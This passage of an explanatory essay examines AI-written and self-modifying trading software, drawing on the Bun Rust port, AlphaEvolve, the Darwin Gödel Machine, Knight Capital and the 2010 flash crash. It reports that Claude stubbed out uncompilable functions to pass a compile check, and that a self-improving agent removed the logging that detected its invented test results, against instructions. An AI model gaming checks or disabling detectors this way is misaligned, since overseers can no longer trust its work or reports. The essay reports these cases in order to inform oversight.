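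Sumner did read some of the code. He watched the agents' output and compared many of the Zig and Rust files side by side. This mattered because the agents sometimes passed a check without doing the job. When he told Claude to get every part to compile, it replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

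The port still introduced 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did. Sumner had fixed all of them by July. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. In one case, the original program did some work inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs that line in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent runs only in the developers' debugging version and is left out of the version users get. Two AI reviewers missed the mistake, and a person comparing matching lines might well have missed it too. In a trading program, the same mistake could remove a check on order size that had worked in every debugging session.

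A human reader would have been more likely to catch another regression. Claude had set a limit to 64 where the original used 2,048 or more, and had labeled the number a placeholder in a comment beside it. This reduced the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that. When they did, they could also trigger an old counting error that Claude had copied from the Zig code.

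Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is the port's best-known critic, though not a neutral one. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" is an overstatement, but his objection to relying on the tests is sound, because a suite that didn't detect a leak in the old program can't show that the new one is free of it. The Rust compiler catches some faults that the suite missed, but about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can use operations that the compiler can't confirm are safe. Sumner says that 78% of these blocks are a single line, typically a link to code in C or C++.

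After the merge, Sumner's team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and added round-the-clock fuzzing of Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and data files. Fuzzing means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what breaks it. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests.

### What users have found since

Early reports were good. A test script from Prisma, a company that runs its customers' programs on Bun, used more than 900 megabytes of memory by about its 96th repetition on the old version. On the Rust version, it peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions. Anthropic put the port into its coding tool Claude Code in June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined the tool in July, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside it, and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices.

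Bun (2026) released the Rust version as stable on 20 August. The next version, 1.4.1, fixed 202 issues, and Bun labels at least 15 of them as regressions in the August release. Web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could give up too early, and some downloads could lose their last part. Bun doesn't attribute these faults to the port in its release notes, and the August release also contained rewritten networking code and many new features. On 10 October, Sumner (2026) listed another 166 fixes in *Bun v1.4.3*. These totals are not a fair measure of damage, because the Zig version also had many bugs and agents now find and fix them faster.

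The project has become harder for people to follow. In the critical account *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, counts 15,800 commits by Bun's own bot in a month, compared with 790 by Sumner. Piirainen also counts more than 5,000 open pull requests.

The most serious flaw to emerge since then came from Brotli, a Google compression library that many programs include, and not from the port. In October the maintainers of Node.js, Bun's older rival, disclosed that an attacker could send specially made compressed data to crash a program or take control of it. Hacktron's *Node2Shell* lists Bun versions from 1.0.21 to 1.4.4 as affected, so the Zig version had the flaw too. According to Help Net Security's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026), a fix had been in Google's public code since 27 February, but Google released no corrected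 version and gave no warning for almost eight months. Bun's translators, reviewers and tests covered Bun's own code, and a trading firm that checks only its own code could also miss a flaw in a library it uses.

Some programmers refused to follow Bun to Rust and started projects from the old code. OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes two of them. The developer of Buz opposes the use of AI but plans to use it to clean up the old code, because he thinks sorting through about 600,000 lines by hand is unrealistic. The developers of Cruller have people review the code, and they have dropped most of Bun's features, keeping only the part that runs finished programs on a server. A trading firm could similarly keep its order-sending code small enough for people to read.

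### Releasing a little at a time

Many software companies first give a new version to a small share of their users, and automatically restore the old version if errors rise. Bun did part of this during three months of preview releases, when volunteers and Claude Code users ran the port before it became the standard version. This method can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, if the faults show up quickly and the company can undo the harm.

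Trading often fails both conditions. A firm can restore the previous version of its program in seconds, but it can't take back the shares the new version bought. A trial with small orders also reveals little about how large orders will affect the market. An order for 50 shares may not move the price, while an order for 50,000 after a successful trial may use up every offer in the order book.

The trial is also likely to miss rare faults. Suppose a program misbehaves only in market conditions that occur on one trading day in 500, or about once every two years. The chance that a 60-day trial includes no such day, and the firm passes the faulty program, is (499/500)^60, or about 89%. If the firm didn't know what might cause faults, 60 days without trouble would only let it conclude, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on fewer than about 5% of days.

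### What a proof can cover

Formal verification covers rare cases as well as common ones. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and a person or an AI proves mathematically that the code meets it for every permitted input. A separate program checks each step of the proof. This suits AI-written code well because people don't have to trust whoever wrote the code or the proof. They still have to trust the checker and read the specification, but the specification may be one page long when the code is thousands.

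Formal verification suits exchanges because their matching rules are exact. In *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021), Natarajan, Sarswat and Singh wrote programs that match buyers with sellers, and proved that the results obey rules regulators care about. For example, nobody trades at a worse price than they asked for, and no order goes unfilled while one with a worse price trades. They also proved that, under suitable rules, there is only one correct amount for each order to trade. A regulator can therefore run the verified program on an exchange's orders and compare the results without seeing the exchange's code. The researchers tried this on data from a real exchange.

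Verification can also expose mistakes in rules that people have already read. In *Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (2017), Passmore and Ignatovich, whose company sells verification software, describe their analysis of the published rules of a dark pool, a private market that hides its orders, run by the bank UBS. They found that the rules for ranking orders were inconsistent, because order A could rank ahead of B, and B ahead of C, without A ranking ahead of C. Each rule looks reasonable alone, so a reader could easily approve them all.

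A trading firm could prove that its program never sends an order for more than 500 shares, never holds more than $10 million of stock, and sends nothing after somebody uses the kill switch. These guarantees are valuable, and they hold however strange the rest of the code is. But the proof covers only what is in the specification. A correct proof that the machines in Wiener's bottle factory would make as many bottles as possible would not have stopped them from making more than the owner could sell.

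There is no agreed specification for "does not destabilise the market", and one is hard to write. A firm might try "our orders never move a price by more than 2% in a minute". Whether that is true depends on how many shares other traders are offering, so the proof has to assume some minimum. The proof then stops applying on days when other traders withdraw their offers, which are the days that matter most. The rule can also forbid reasonable trading and allow harmful trading. A program that buys heavily on real good news may push the price up 5% in a minute, and the new price may be the right one. But a program could push a price down 1% every minute for an hour, leaving it 45% lower, without breaking the rule.

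## Programs that rewrite their own trading code

A test, trial or proof covers the version of a program that the firm checked. Many trading programs update themselves, so they soon differ from that version. How far the earlier check still applies depends on what the program can change.

### Three degrees of self-change

A simple trading program might buy a share when its average price over the last 5 days rises above its average over the last 20, and never order more than 500 shares. In refitting, the program changes numbers inside fixed code. Every night it might try other pairs of numbers on recent prices, and replace 5 and 20 with 7 and 30. In strategy generation, the program writes new trading rules, such as buying one oil company's shares and selling another's when their prices drift apart. It runs them inside a framework that people wrote, which still enforces the 500-share limit. In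 framework rewriting, the program can also change the framework, including the order limit, the way it counts losses, and the procedure for accepting new versions.

A program that only refits its parameters isn't strictly self-modifying, but its behaviour can still change a lot. Suppose it sizes its positions in inverse proportion to the square of recent volatility (how much prices swing from day to day). If volatility halves, its positions become four times as large, even though its code hasn't changed.

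Refitting models is routine in finance. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes machine learning as a generation of financial automation between fixed-rule algorithms and AI agents.

Most of what is publicly known about programs that generate trading strategies comes from research. Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MadEvolve*, had language models rewrite code that trades Bitcoin, and Sharma and Shroff (2026), in *AlgoEvolve*, did the same for shares. Neither team traded with real money. *QuantEvolve* (2025) and *AutoScientist-Quant* (2026) describe similar work. *MadEvolve* also describes systems from the investment firms BlackRock and Bridgewater, but those use language models to analyse companies and make forecasts, not to rewrite trading code. Trading firms may well generate strategies in private, since a firm with a profitable method has little reason to publish it.

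No trading firm appears to have announced that it lets a program rewrite its own risk checks while trading real money. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) says that an agentic trading system would adapt its strategy and maintain its risk controls by itself, but this defines a category and does not describe a system in use. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants or within tight limits. That fits the caution about trading that firms reported in the Bank of England and FCA's survey.

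### The search loop

Most programs that write better programs use the same loop. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, is the best-known example. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate program. A language model receives some of the better programs from a pool and writes altered versions. The evaluator scores these, the good ones join the pool, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

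In trading, the score might be the profit a program would have made on last year's prices. The model might take the moving-average program above and add a rule against trading on days when the company reports its results. If the profit rises from $40,000 to $46,000, the new version stays in the pool and the model may build on it in the next round.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that a scheduling rule AlphaEvolve found had run in Google's data centres for over a year and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Other firms can now use AlphaEvolve too, since according to Nawalgaria, a product manager at Google, it became generally available to cloud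 customers in July 2026. There are also open-source versions, and *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

AlphaEvolve improves other programs, whereas the coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) improves itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead. Their system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads its own test logs, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code to create a child. The system then scores the child on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

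Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the agent went from solving 20% of SWE-bench tasks to solving 50%. The best agents now do much better, so the size of the gain is more interesting than the final score. The agent improved the tools and working methods around its language model, which never changed. For example, it began to edit single passages instead of overwriting whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

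The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its procedure for choosing parent agents and deciding which of their children to keep. *Hyperagents* (2026) also makes the mechanism that produces new versions editable, which is the coding equivalent of framework rewriting. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists other successors, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine and Live-SWE-Agent. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

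Much of the progress in such loops is less inventive than it looks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four search systems on mathematical and programming tasks. The most common type of edit was changing numbers. Ordinary numerical tuning of half-finished mathematical programs matched or beat the final result of the full search in 13 of 15 cases. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. So a system that can generate new strategies may spend much of its time refitting existing ones.

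### Higher scores without better work

The loop keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw this repeatedly and call it a "cheating phenomenon". In some problems, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the evaluator checked it only at separate points, so a function that was negative between them could pass. A trading evaluator that checks a position limit at the end of every minute has the same weakness, because a program could exceed the limit between checks.

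Zhang and colleagues give a clearer case, in which an agent's language model sometimes claimed to have run tests it hadn't run and invented the results. They had the system try to evolve a version that no longer did this. To detect invented results, they added special markers to the log whenever the agent really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications by removing the code that logged the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The detector then found nothing, although the model was still inventing results. The best agent that improved without cheating scored 1.67, so a firm that deployed the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that cheated. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that cheating was more frequent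 when they left it visible.

A program can also score well without trading. Sharma and Shroff found in preliminary trials that some strategies satisfied every risk constraint because they never traded, so the researchers changed the score to reward total return and consistency across shares. A strategy that never trades is harmless and easy to notice, unlike one that has switched off a detector.

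The work needed to build a good evaluator is hard to predict. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem in a few hours at most, but mathematicians often start with an exact definition of a better answer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A trading firm that wants profit without unacceptable risk or illegal conduct is probably closer to the situation of these experts.

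### Slow designers and fast traders

The objection that large language models are too slow has some merit, because the fastest traders react to a price change within millionths of a second, while a model needs seconds to write an answer.

A language model that is too slow to trade can still write the program that trades, and researchers now build such systems. Sharma and Shroff use language models only to design strategies. Each strategy runs as an ordinary Python program that never calls a model, so the model adds no delay. Georgiev and colleagues take the same approach in mathematics, where one slow call to a model produces a search program that examines millions of candidates with little computation. If a model takes 30 seconds to write a trading program, and that program takes 10 microseconds per decision, the program can make three million decisions in the time the model took to write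 it.

Sharma and Shroff's strategies decide only once every five minutes, so they don't show that AI-designed programs can win at the highest speeds. But speed is a promising target for a search loop, because a firm can measure a program's running time exactly and as often as it likes. Pelleriti and colleagues say this is why tuning low-level code for graphics chips is a particularly active use of these loops. Better code still won't move a firm's computers closer to the exchange or supply the specialised hardware that the fastest firms use. And while the AI spends 30 seconds repairing a mistake in its code, the faulty program can make another three million decisions.

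### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Traders usually summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate (roughly what safe government debt pays) divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A strategy that earns 10% a year above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

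Suppose a strategy is worthless, so its true Sharpe ratio is zero. Its measured daily Sharpe ratio over T trading days will still differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. Traders annualize the daily ratio by multiplying it by √252, because a year has about 252 trading days. With one year of data the two factors cancel, so the measured annual ratio follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Testing 1,000 unrelated worthless strategies and keeping the best is then like drawing 1,000 numbers from this curve and keeping the largest.

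For N draws, the expected largest value is approximately

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e about 2.718. With N = 1,000, this gives 0.423 × 3.09 + 0.577 × 3.38, or 3.26. Exact calculation gives 3.24. So the best of 1,000 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 3.25, which most investors would find spectacular.

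More data reduce the effect. With y years of data, the expected best ratio falls by a factor of √y.

| Worthless strategies tested | Expected best annual Sharpe ratio on one year of data | Years of data needed to bring it down to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 24 |

Faster code writing can do more harm than the slow rise in the middle column suggests. If a firm accepts any strategy with a ratio above 2 on one year of data, a worthless strategy has about a 2.3% chance of passing. A team that tests ten strategies a year will accept a worthless one about every four years, whereas an AI system that tests 10,000 will accept about 230 a year. Good ideas are unlikely to multiply as quickly, so a growing share of the strategies the firm accepts will be worthless. The firm can't make up for this by collecting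 data faster, because a year of trading takes a year, and prices from 24 years ago may have little bearing on today's market.

David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed a correction in 2014, the deflated Sharpe ratio:

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)·SR²/4) )

SR is the strategy's measured daily Sharpe ratio, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The skewness of the strategy's returns, s, measures how lopsided they are, and their kurtosis, k, measures how often extreme values occur. SR₀ is the best ratio to expect from luck, given by the formula for E[max] multiplied by the standard deviation of the ratios across all the strategies tried. The result is the confidence level that the strategy's true ratio is above SR₀.

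If the best of 1,000 strategies shows an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.5 on one year of data, and its returns are normal, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 60%. A firm that ignored the other 999 would set SR₀ to zero and get 99.97%. The strategy would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4.9 to reach 95% confidence.

The correction depends on an accurate count of the strategies tried. An automated loop can log every candidate, while people forget the ideas they dropped. But many candidates are near-copies of each other, which makes the effective number smaller than the logged count. The language model's training may push the number back up, because the model has read about strategies that other people published after they did well on the same price history, and the firm's log doesn't include the failures those people left out.

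Kvasiuk and colleagues ask whether such a loop is doing research or just collecting lucky results. They argue that a language model draws on economic reasoning and the research literature rather than guessing at random. If the improvements are real, results on data the loop has never used should improve along with the backtest. They report that this happened for code that decides how much to hold and how to place orders, where results dropped much less on new data than pure luck would predict. Code that forecasts prices showed some real signal and some overfitting, which means it had partly fitted accidents of the past. When the loop changed both kinds of code together, it reached the highest Sharpe ratio on new data but also lost the largest share of its profit when it moved from old data to new.

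This is decent evidence that the loops can find something real, but it comes from one asset in a simulated market, tested over nine months. A worthless strategy has about a one in six chance of showing an annual ratio above 1.15 over that period. Pelleriti and colleagues also found overfitting in programming contests. When they rescored the winning programs on hidden tests, two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. Similarly, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on a second benchmark, Polyglot, rose by 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but by only 16.5 on the full benchmark.

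Sharma and Shroff report an annual Sharpe ratio of 5.60. Whether luck could produce this depends mostly on the number of test days. Over 200 days, the best of about a million independent worthless strategies would reach roughly 5.5, but over 20 days, about ten strategies would be enough. An outer loop in their system also rewrites the instructions to the strategy-writing model and keeps the versions whose strategies do best in the test period. That makes the test period part of the search, so only later data can give an independent check.

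A reader can catch some mistakes in the winning program but may not be able to tell whether it won by luck. The program is often short enough to read, since AlphaEvolve typically works on up to a few hundred lines, and nobody has to read the thousands of rejected candidates. A reader could spot a strategy that uses the closing price to decide what to buy at noon. But a lucky strategy may look as sensible as a good one, and its code doesn't show how many attempts failed.

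### What approval of one version covers

The loop may replace a program that a firm's reviewers have read and approved. Pelleriti and colleagues tested how closely the new version might resemble the old. For each of 36 moments when a search had found a new best program, they gave a model exactly the same input ten times. The model almost always wrote a program that ran, and the new programs typically recovered about three quarters of the original score, but they were almost never the same program. A firm that has approved the model and its instructions therefore still needs to approve the code they produce.

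Even small risks add up over many versions. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault and nobody reviews the code, the chance of at least one serious fault in 100 rewrites is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A new version can also be worse than the one it replaces. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent descends from versions that scored worse than their parents. This does no harm in a laboratory and may even help the search, but a firm that deployed every version would have traded with the bad ones.

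A firm could require fresh approval for every rewrite, but refitting would still change the program between approvals. If the program contains a neural network, small differences in its input can also produce very different outputs. Researchers once changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people saw no difference, but a neural network classified it as a gibbon. In a 2024 speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall asked whether a tiny change in market prices could likewise flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", either by accident or because somebody intended it. Reviewers could not rule this out even if they had approved every line of the code.

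### What a profit target rewards

A profit target can fail in the same way as Wiener's bottle factory. Suppose a strategy amounts to selling insurance against a crash. It earns 0.05% of the firm's capital on 499 days out of 500, and loses 50% on the remaining day. On average it loses about 0.05% a day. But a year of 252 trading days has about a 60% chance of containing no crash, and in such a year the strategy makes a profit every day. Its Sharpe ratio for that year would be higher than that of almost any sound strategy, because its returns barely vary. The deflated Sharpe ratio wouldn't reveal the problem, because it can't correct for a loss that isn't in the data. An experienced trader who read the code might well recognise what the strategy was doing.

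A simulator can also reward reckless trading. Kvasiuk and colleagues point out that if a backtest leaves out market impact, the most profitable position is unrealistically large, so they deduct an estimate of that impact from the program's profit. Sharma and Shroff charge a flat 0.1% for each trade, which is reasonable for small orders, but the rate doesn't rise for larger ones. In live trading, profit counts toward the program's target whether it comes from predicting a price or pushing it, and whether the program competes with other traders or learns to keep prices high alongside them.

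Framework rewriting lets the search change the risk checks too. A loss limit usually costs money, because it closes positions that would have recovered. If last year had no crash, a version without the limit will probably show a higher profit on last year's prices. The loop would then keep that version, just as it would keep a better forecast. A reviewer would easily notice the missing limit, provided they read the new version before it began trading.

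## Losses that grow faster than people can intervene

A missing loss limit costs a firm nothing until its program starts to lose money. After that, the damage depends on how fast the program loses and how long people take to stop it. In the simplest case,

loss = rate of loss × (time to notice + time to decide + time to stop)

The sum in brackets is the intervention time. Suppose a program loses $1 million a minute, and its owners need two minutes to notice, six to decide what to do and two to stop it. They lose $10 million. If an alarm cut the time to notice to one second, they would still lose about $8 million, because most of the delay comes from deciding.

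People can shorten all three times by using better monitoring screens, agreeing beforehand who may switch the program off, and practising the shutdown. But even someone watching the right number with a finger on the button needs about a second to react, and real decisions usually take minutes. Stopping anything faster requires an automatic limit, so people make the decision in advance, when they set the limit.

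The loss often grows faster than the formula suggests, because a faulty program that keeps buying holds more and more shares. If it buys v dollars of shares a minute while the price falls by a fraction g each minute, the loss after t minutes is roughly ½vgt². At $10 million of purchases a minute and a fall of 0.1% a minute, the firm loses $0.5 million in ten minutes and $2 million in twenty, so taking twice as long to intervene quadruples the loss.

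### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, investigated Knight's failure and published its findings as *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in a program called SMARS, which took "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. A parent order for 500 shares might become five child orders for 100 each. Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on 1 August. Knight meant the new code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. To switch on the new code, its programmers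 reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag therefore still switched on Power Peg on the missed server.

Power Peg had worked safely when Knight used it, because it counted the shares it had traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS, and the old code would no longer stop when the order was filled. Knight didn't test Power Peg again after the change. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to SMARS.

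From about 8:01 that morning, orders for trading before the market opened set off automatic emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before the 9:30 opening. The emails could have warned Knight, but it had not designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read such messages when they arrived. The firm therefore had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before the intervention time began.

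After the market opened, the defective code turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The trades covered 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74 companies, and would have to buy them back. It eventually lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

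Knight built up unwanted positions at an average of about $148 million a minute. Its $460 million loss averages about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes, but that isn't the speed at which it lost money, because the SEC's total includes whatever Knight lost on the positions after the orders stopped. The table estimates what Knight would have lost if it had stopped the orders sooner, assuming it built up positions at the same average pace and lost the same 7% of each. It probably overstates the smaller losses, since a firm can sell a small holding with less effect on the price.

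| Intervention time | Unwanted positions | Loss at the same proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |
| 10 minutes | $1.5 billion | $102 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $170,000 |

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were accumulating. At the average pace, the account would have exceeded it in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to SMARS, so exceeding it did not block any orders.

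Senior staff at Knight saw a large volume of positions in the account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from because the account held positions from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading.

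One of the team's attempted repairs made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The trouble had started on the new code's first day, and going back to the previous version is a standard remedy. But customers' orders still carried the flag, and without the new code, the flag switched on Power Peg on those seven servers too. If the orders were spread evenly, the number feeding the fault could have risen eightfold.

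A reviewer who read every line of the new code might have found nothing wrong with it, since it worked on all the servers that had it. Someone who knew the flag's history might have objected to reusing it, and a fresh test of Power Peg in 2005 would have exposed the missing count. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the event. Still, Power Peg was somewhat like unread code, because although people had written it, it had been out of use for nine years and apparently nobody at Knight was thinking about it.

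Knight had also had a smaller accident in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using data from a weekend test after trading resumed on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders. SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement over the 2012 event, the agency's first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

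### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, although no news explained either move. The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall.

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes a long extract. Markets were already nervous about Greek debt that day. By 2:30 pm, offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

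At 2:32 a fund company, widely identified as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute "without regard to price or time", and the sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had sold both manually and with several algorithms that took price into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

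An algorithm that sells a fixed share of trading volume can speed up its own selling. Suppose it sells 9% of total volume, other investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands k times. In the steady state, total volume is 10,000/(1 − 0.09k) contracts a minute. If nobody resells, k is 1 and the algorithm sells about 990 contracts a minute. If k is 5, it sells about 1,640, and if k is 10, it sells 9,000. If k is above about 11, volume grows without limit. The algorithm responds to the extra trades as if the market could absorb more, even though no new investor has decided to buy.

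Something like this seems to have happened. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold large positions for long. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but their holdings rose by only about 200. Meanwhile, offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

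The last part of the fall was too fast for anyone to stop by hand. In Senate testimony for CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, Duffy (2010) said the price dropped 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. Several traders sold only 1,100 contracts in that time. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard triggers when waiting orders would push the price beyond a set range, six points for the E-mini, according to *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues. During the pause, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and prices stabilised and began to rise.

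Trouble continued in individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether some disaster had occurred that they hadn't heard about. Some firms traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely. Sellers then met placeholder bids as low as one cent, which market makers had posted only to satisfy a duty to quote prices. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 to a cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. By 3:00, investors had made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

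Automatic pauses probably helped in the futures market but made things worse for individual shares. The exchange's pause stopped buyers and sellers together, but when a firm paused its own system, it withdrew its offers to buy while other people's sell orders kept arriving. Regulators later introduced circuit breakers for single shares.

### What caused the crash

CME Group (2010) rejected the emphasis on the fund company's order. It calculated that the company accounted for less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group had an interest in showing that its market worked well, but its figures are compatible with the official ones. According to the regulators' staffs, the company had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

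The order could still have turned longer-term investors as a group from net buyers into net sellers. Between 2:32 and 2:45, those who were selling sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those who were buying bought only about 50,000. Without the algorithm's 35,000, the group would have bought slightly more than it sold. Other investors might have behaved differently without the order, so this isn't proof, but it is a good reason to take the official explanation seriously.

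The US government later also blamed a London trader, Navinder Sarao, who had placed large orders to sell E-minis that he meant to cancel. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that more people want to sell. Sarao eventually pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, but that doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, reconstructed the order book to the millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he did. They found that orders as far from the current price as his had little or no effect on later prices. They judged the government's earlier explanation consistent with the data.

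They were less sure about the recovery. As the crash began, reports of trades in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived increasingly late. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have stayed away because they couldn't trust the data, and returned when the labels showed them that the reports were late. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators' staffs did not think that delays were the main cause. Still, the five-second pause may not have been enough on its own to start the recovery.

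Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, offer another explanation. Normally, traders called arbitrageurs buy in a market where a large seller has pushed the price down and resell in another where it is higher. As Menkveld (2017) explains, this connects the seller with buyers in other markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller must rely on buyers in one market, and a sudden price jump becomes more likely. The evidence for this is only suggestive, and it doesn't exclude the other explanations. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", which still seems a fair summary.

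Reading the code probably would not have helped. The selling algorithm was simple enough to describe in one sentence, and it ignored price by design, not because of a hidden bug. The fast traders' programs don't seem to have malfunctioned either. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading with the three previous days and found that its relationship to prices did not change when the market fell. These programs normally held only small positions. Someone reviewing one firm's code could not have worked out that the combined net holdings of the fast traders and other short-term intermediaries would never exceed 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

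Access to the code would have helped investigators afterwards. Researchers can see the orders placed that day, but Aldrich and colleagues point out that they don't have the specifications of the algorithms that were trading, so they have to guess what prompted the orders. This is partly why the causes remain in dispute.

### Price moves shorter than a reaction

The 2010 crash lasted minutes, but many smaller ones are over in less than a second. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues counted them in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013). They searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for cases where a price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market. They noted that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65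 seconds just to realise that her king is in check.

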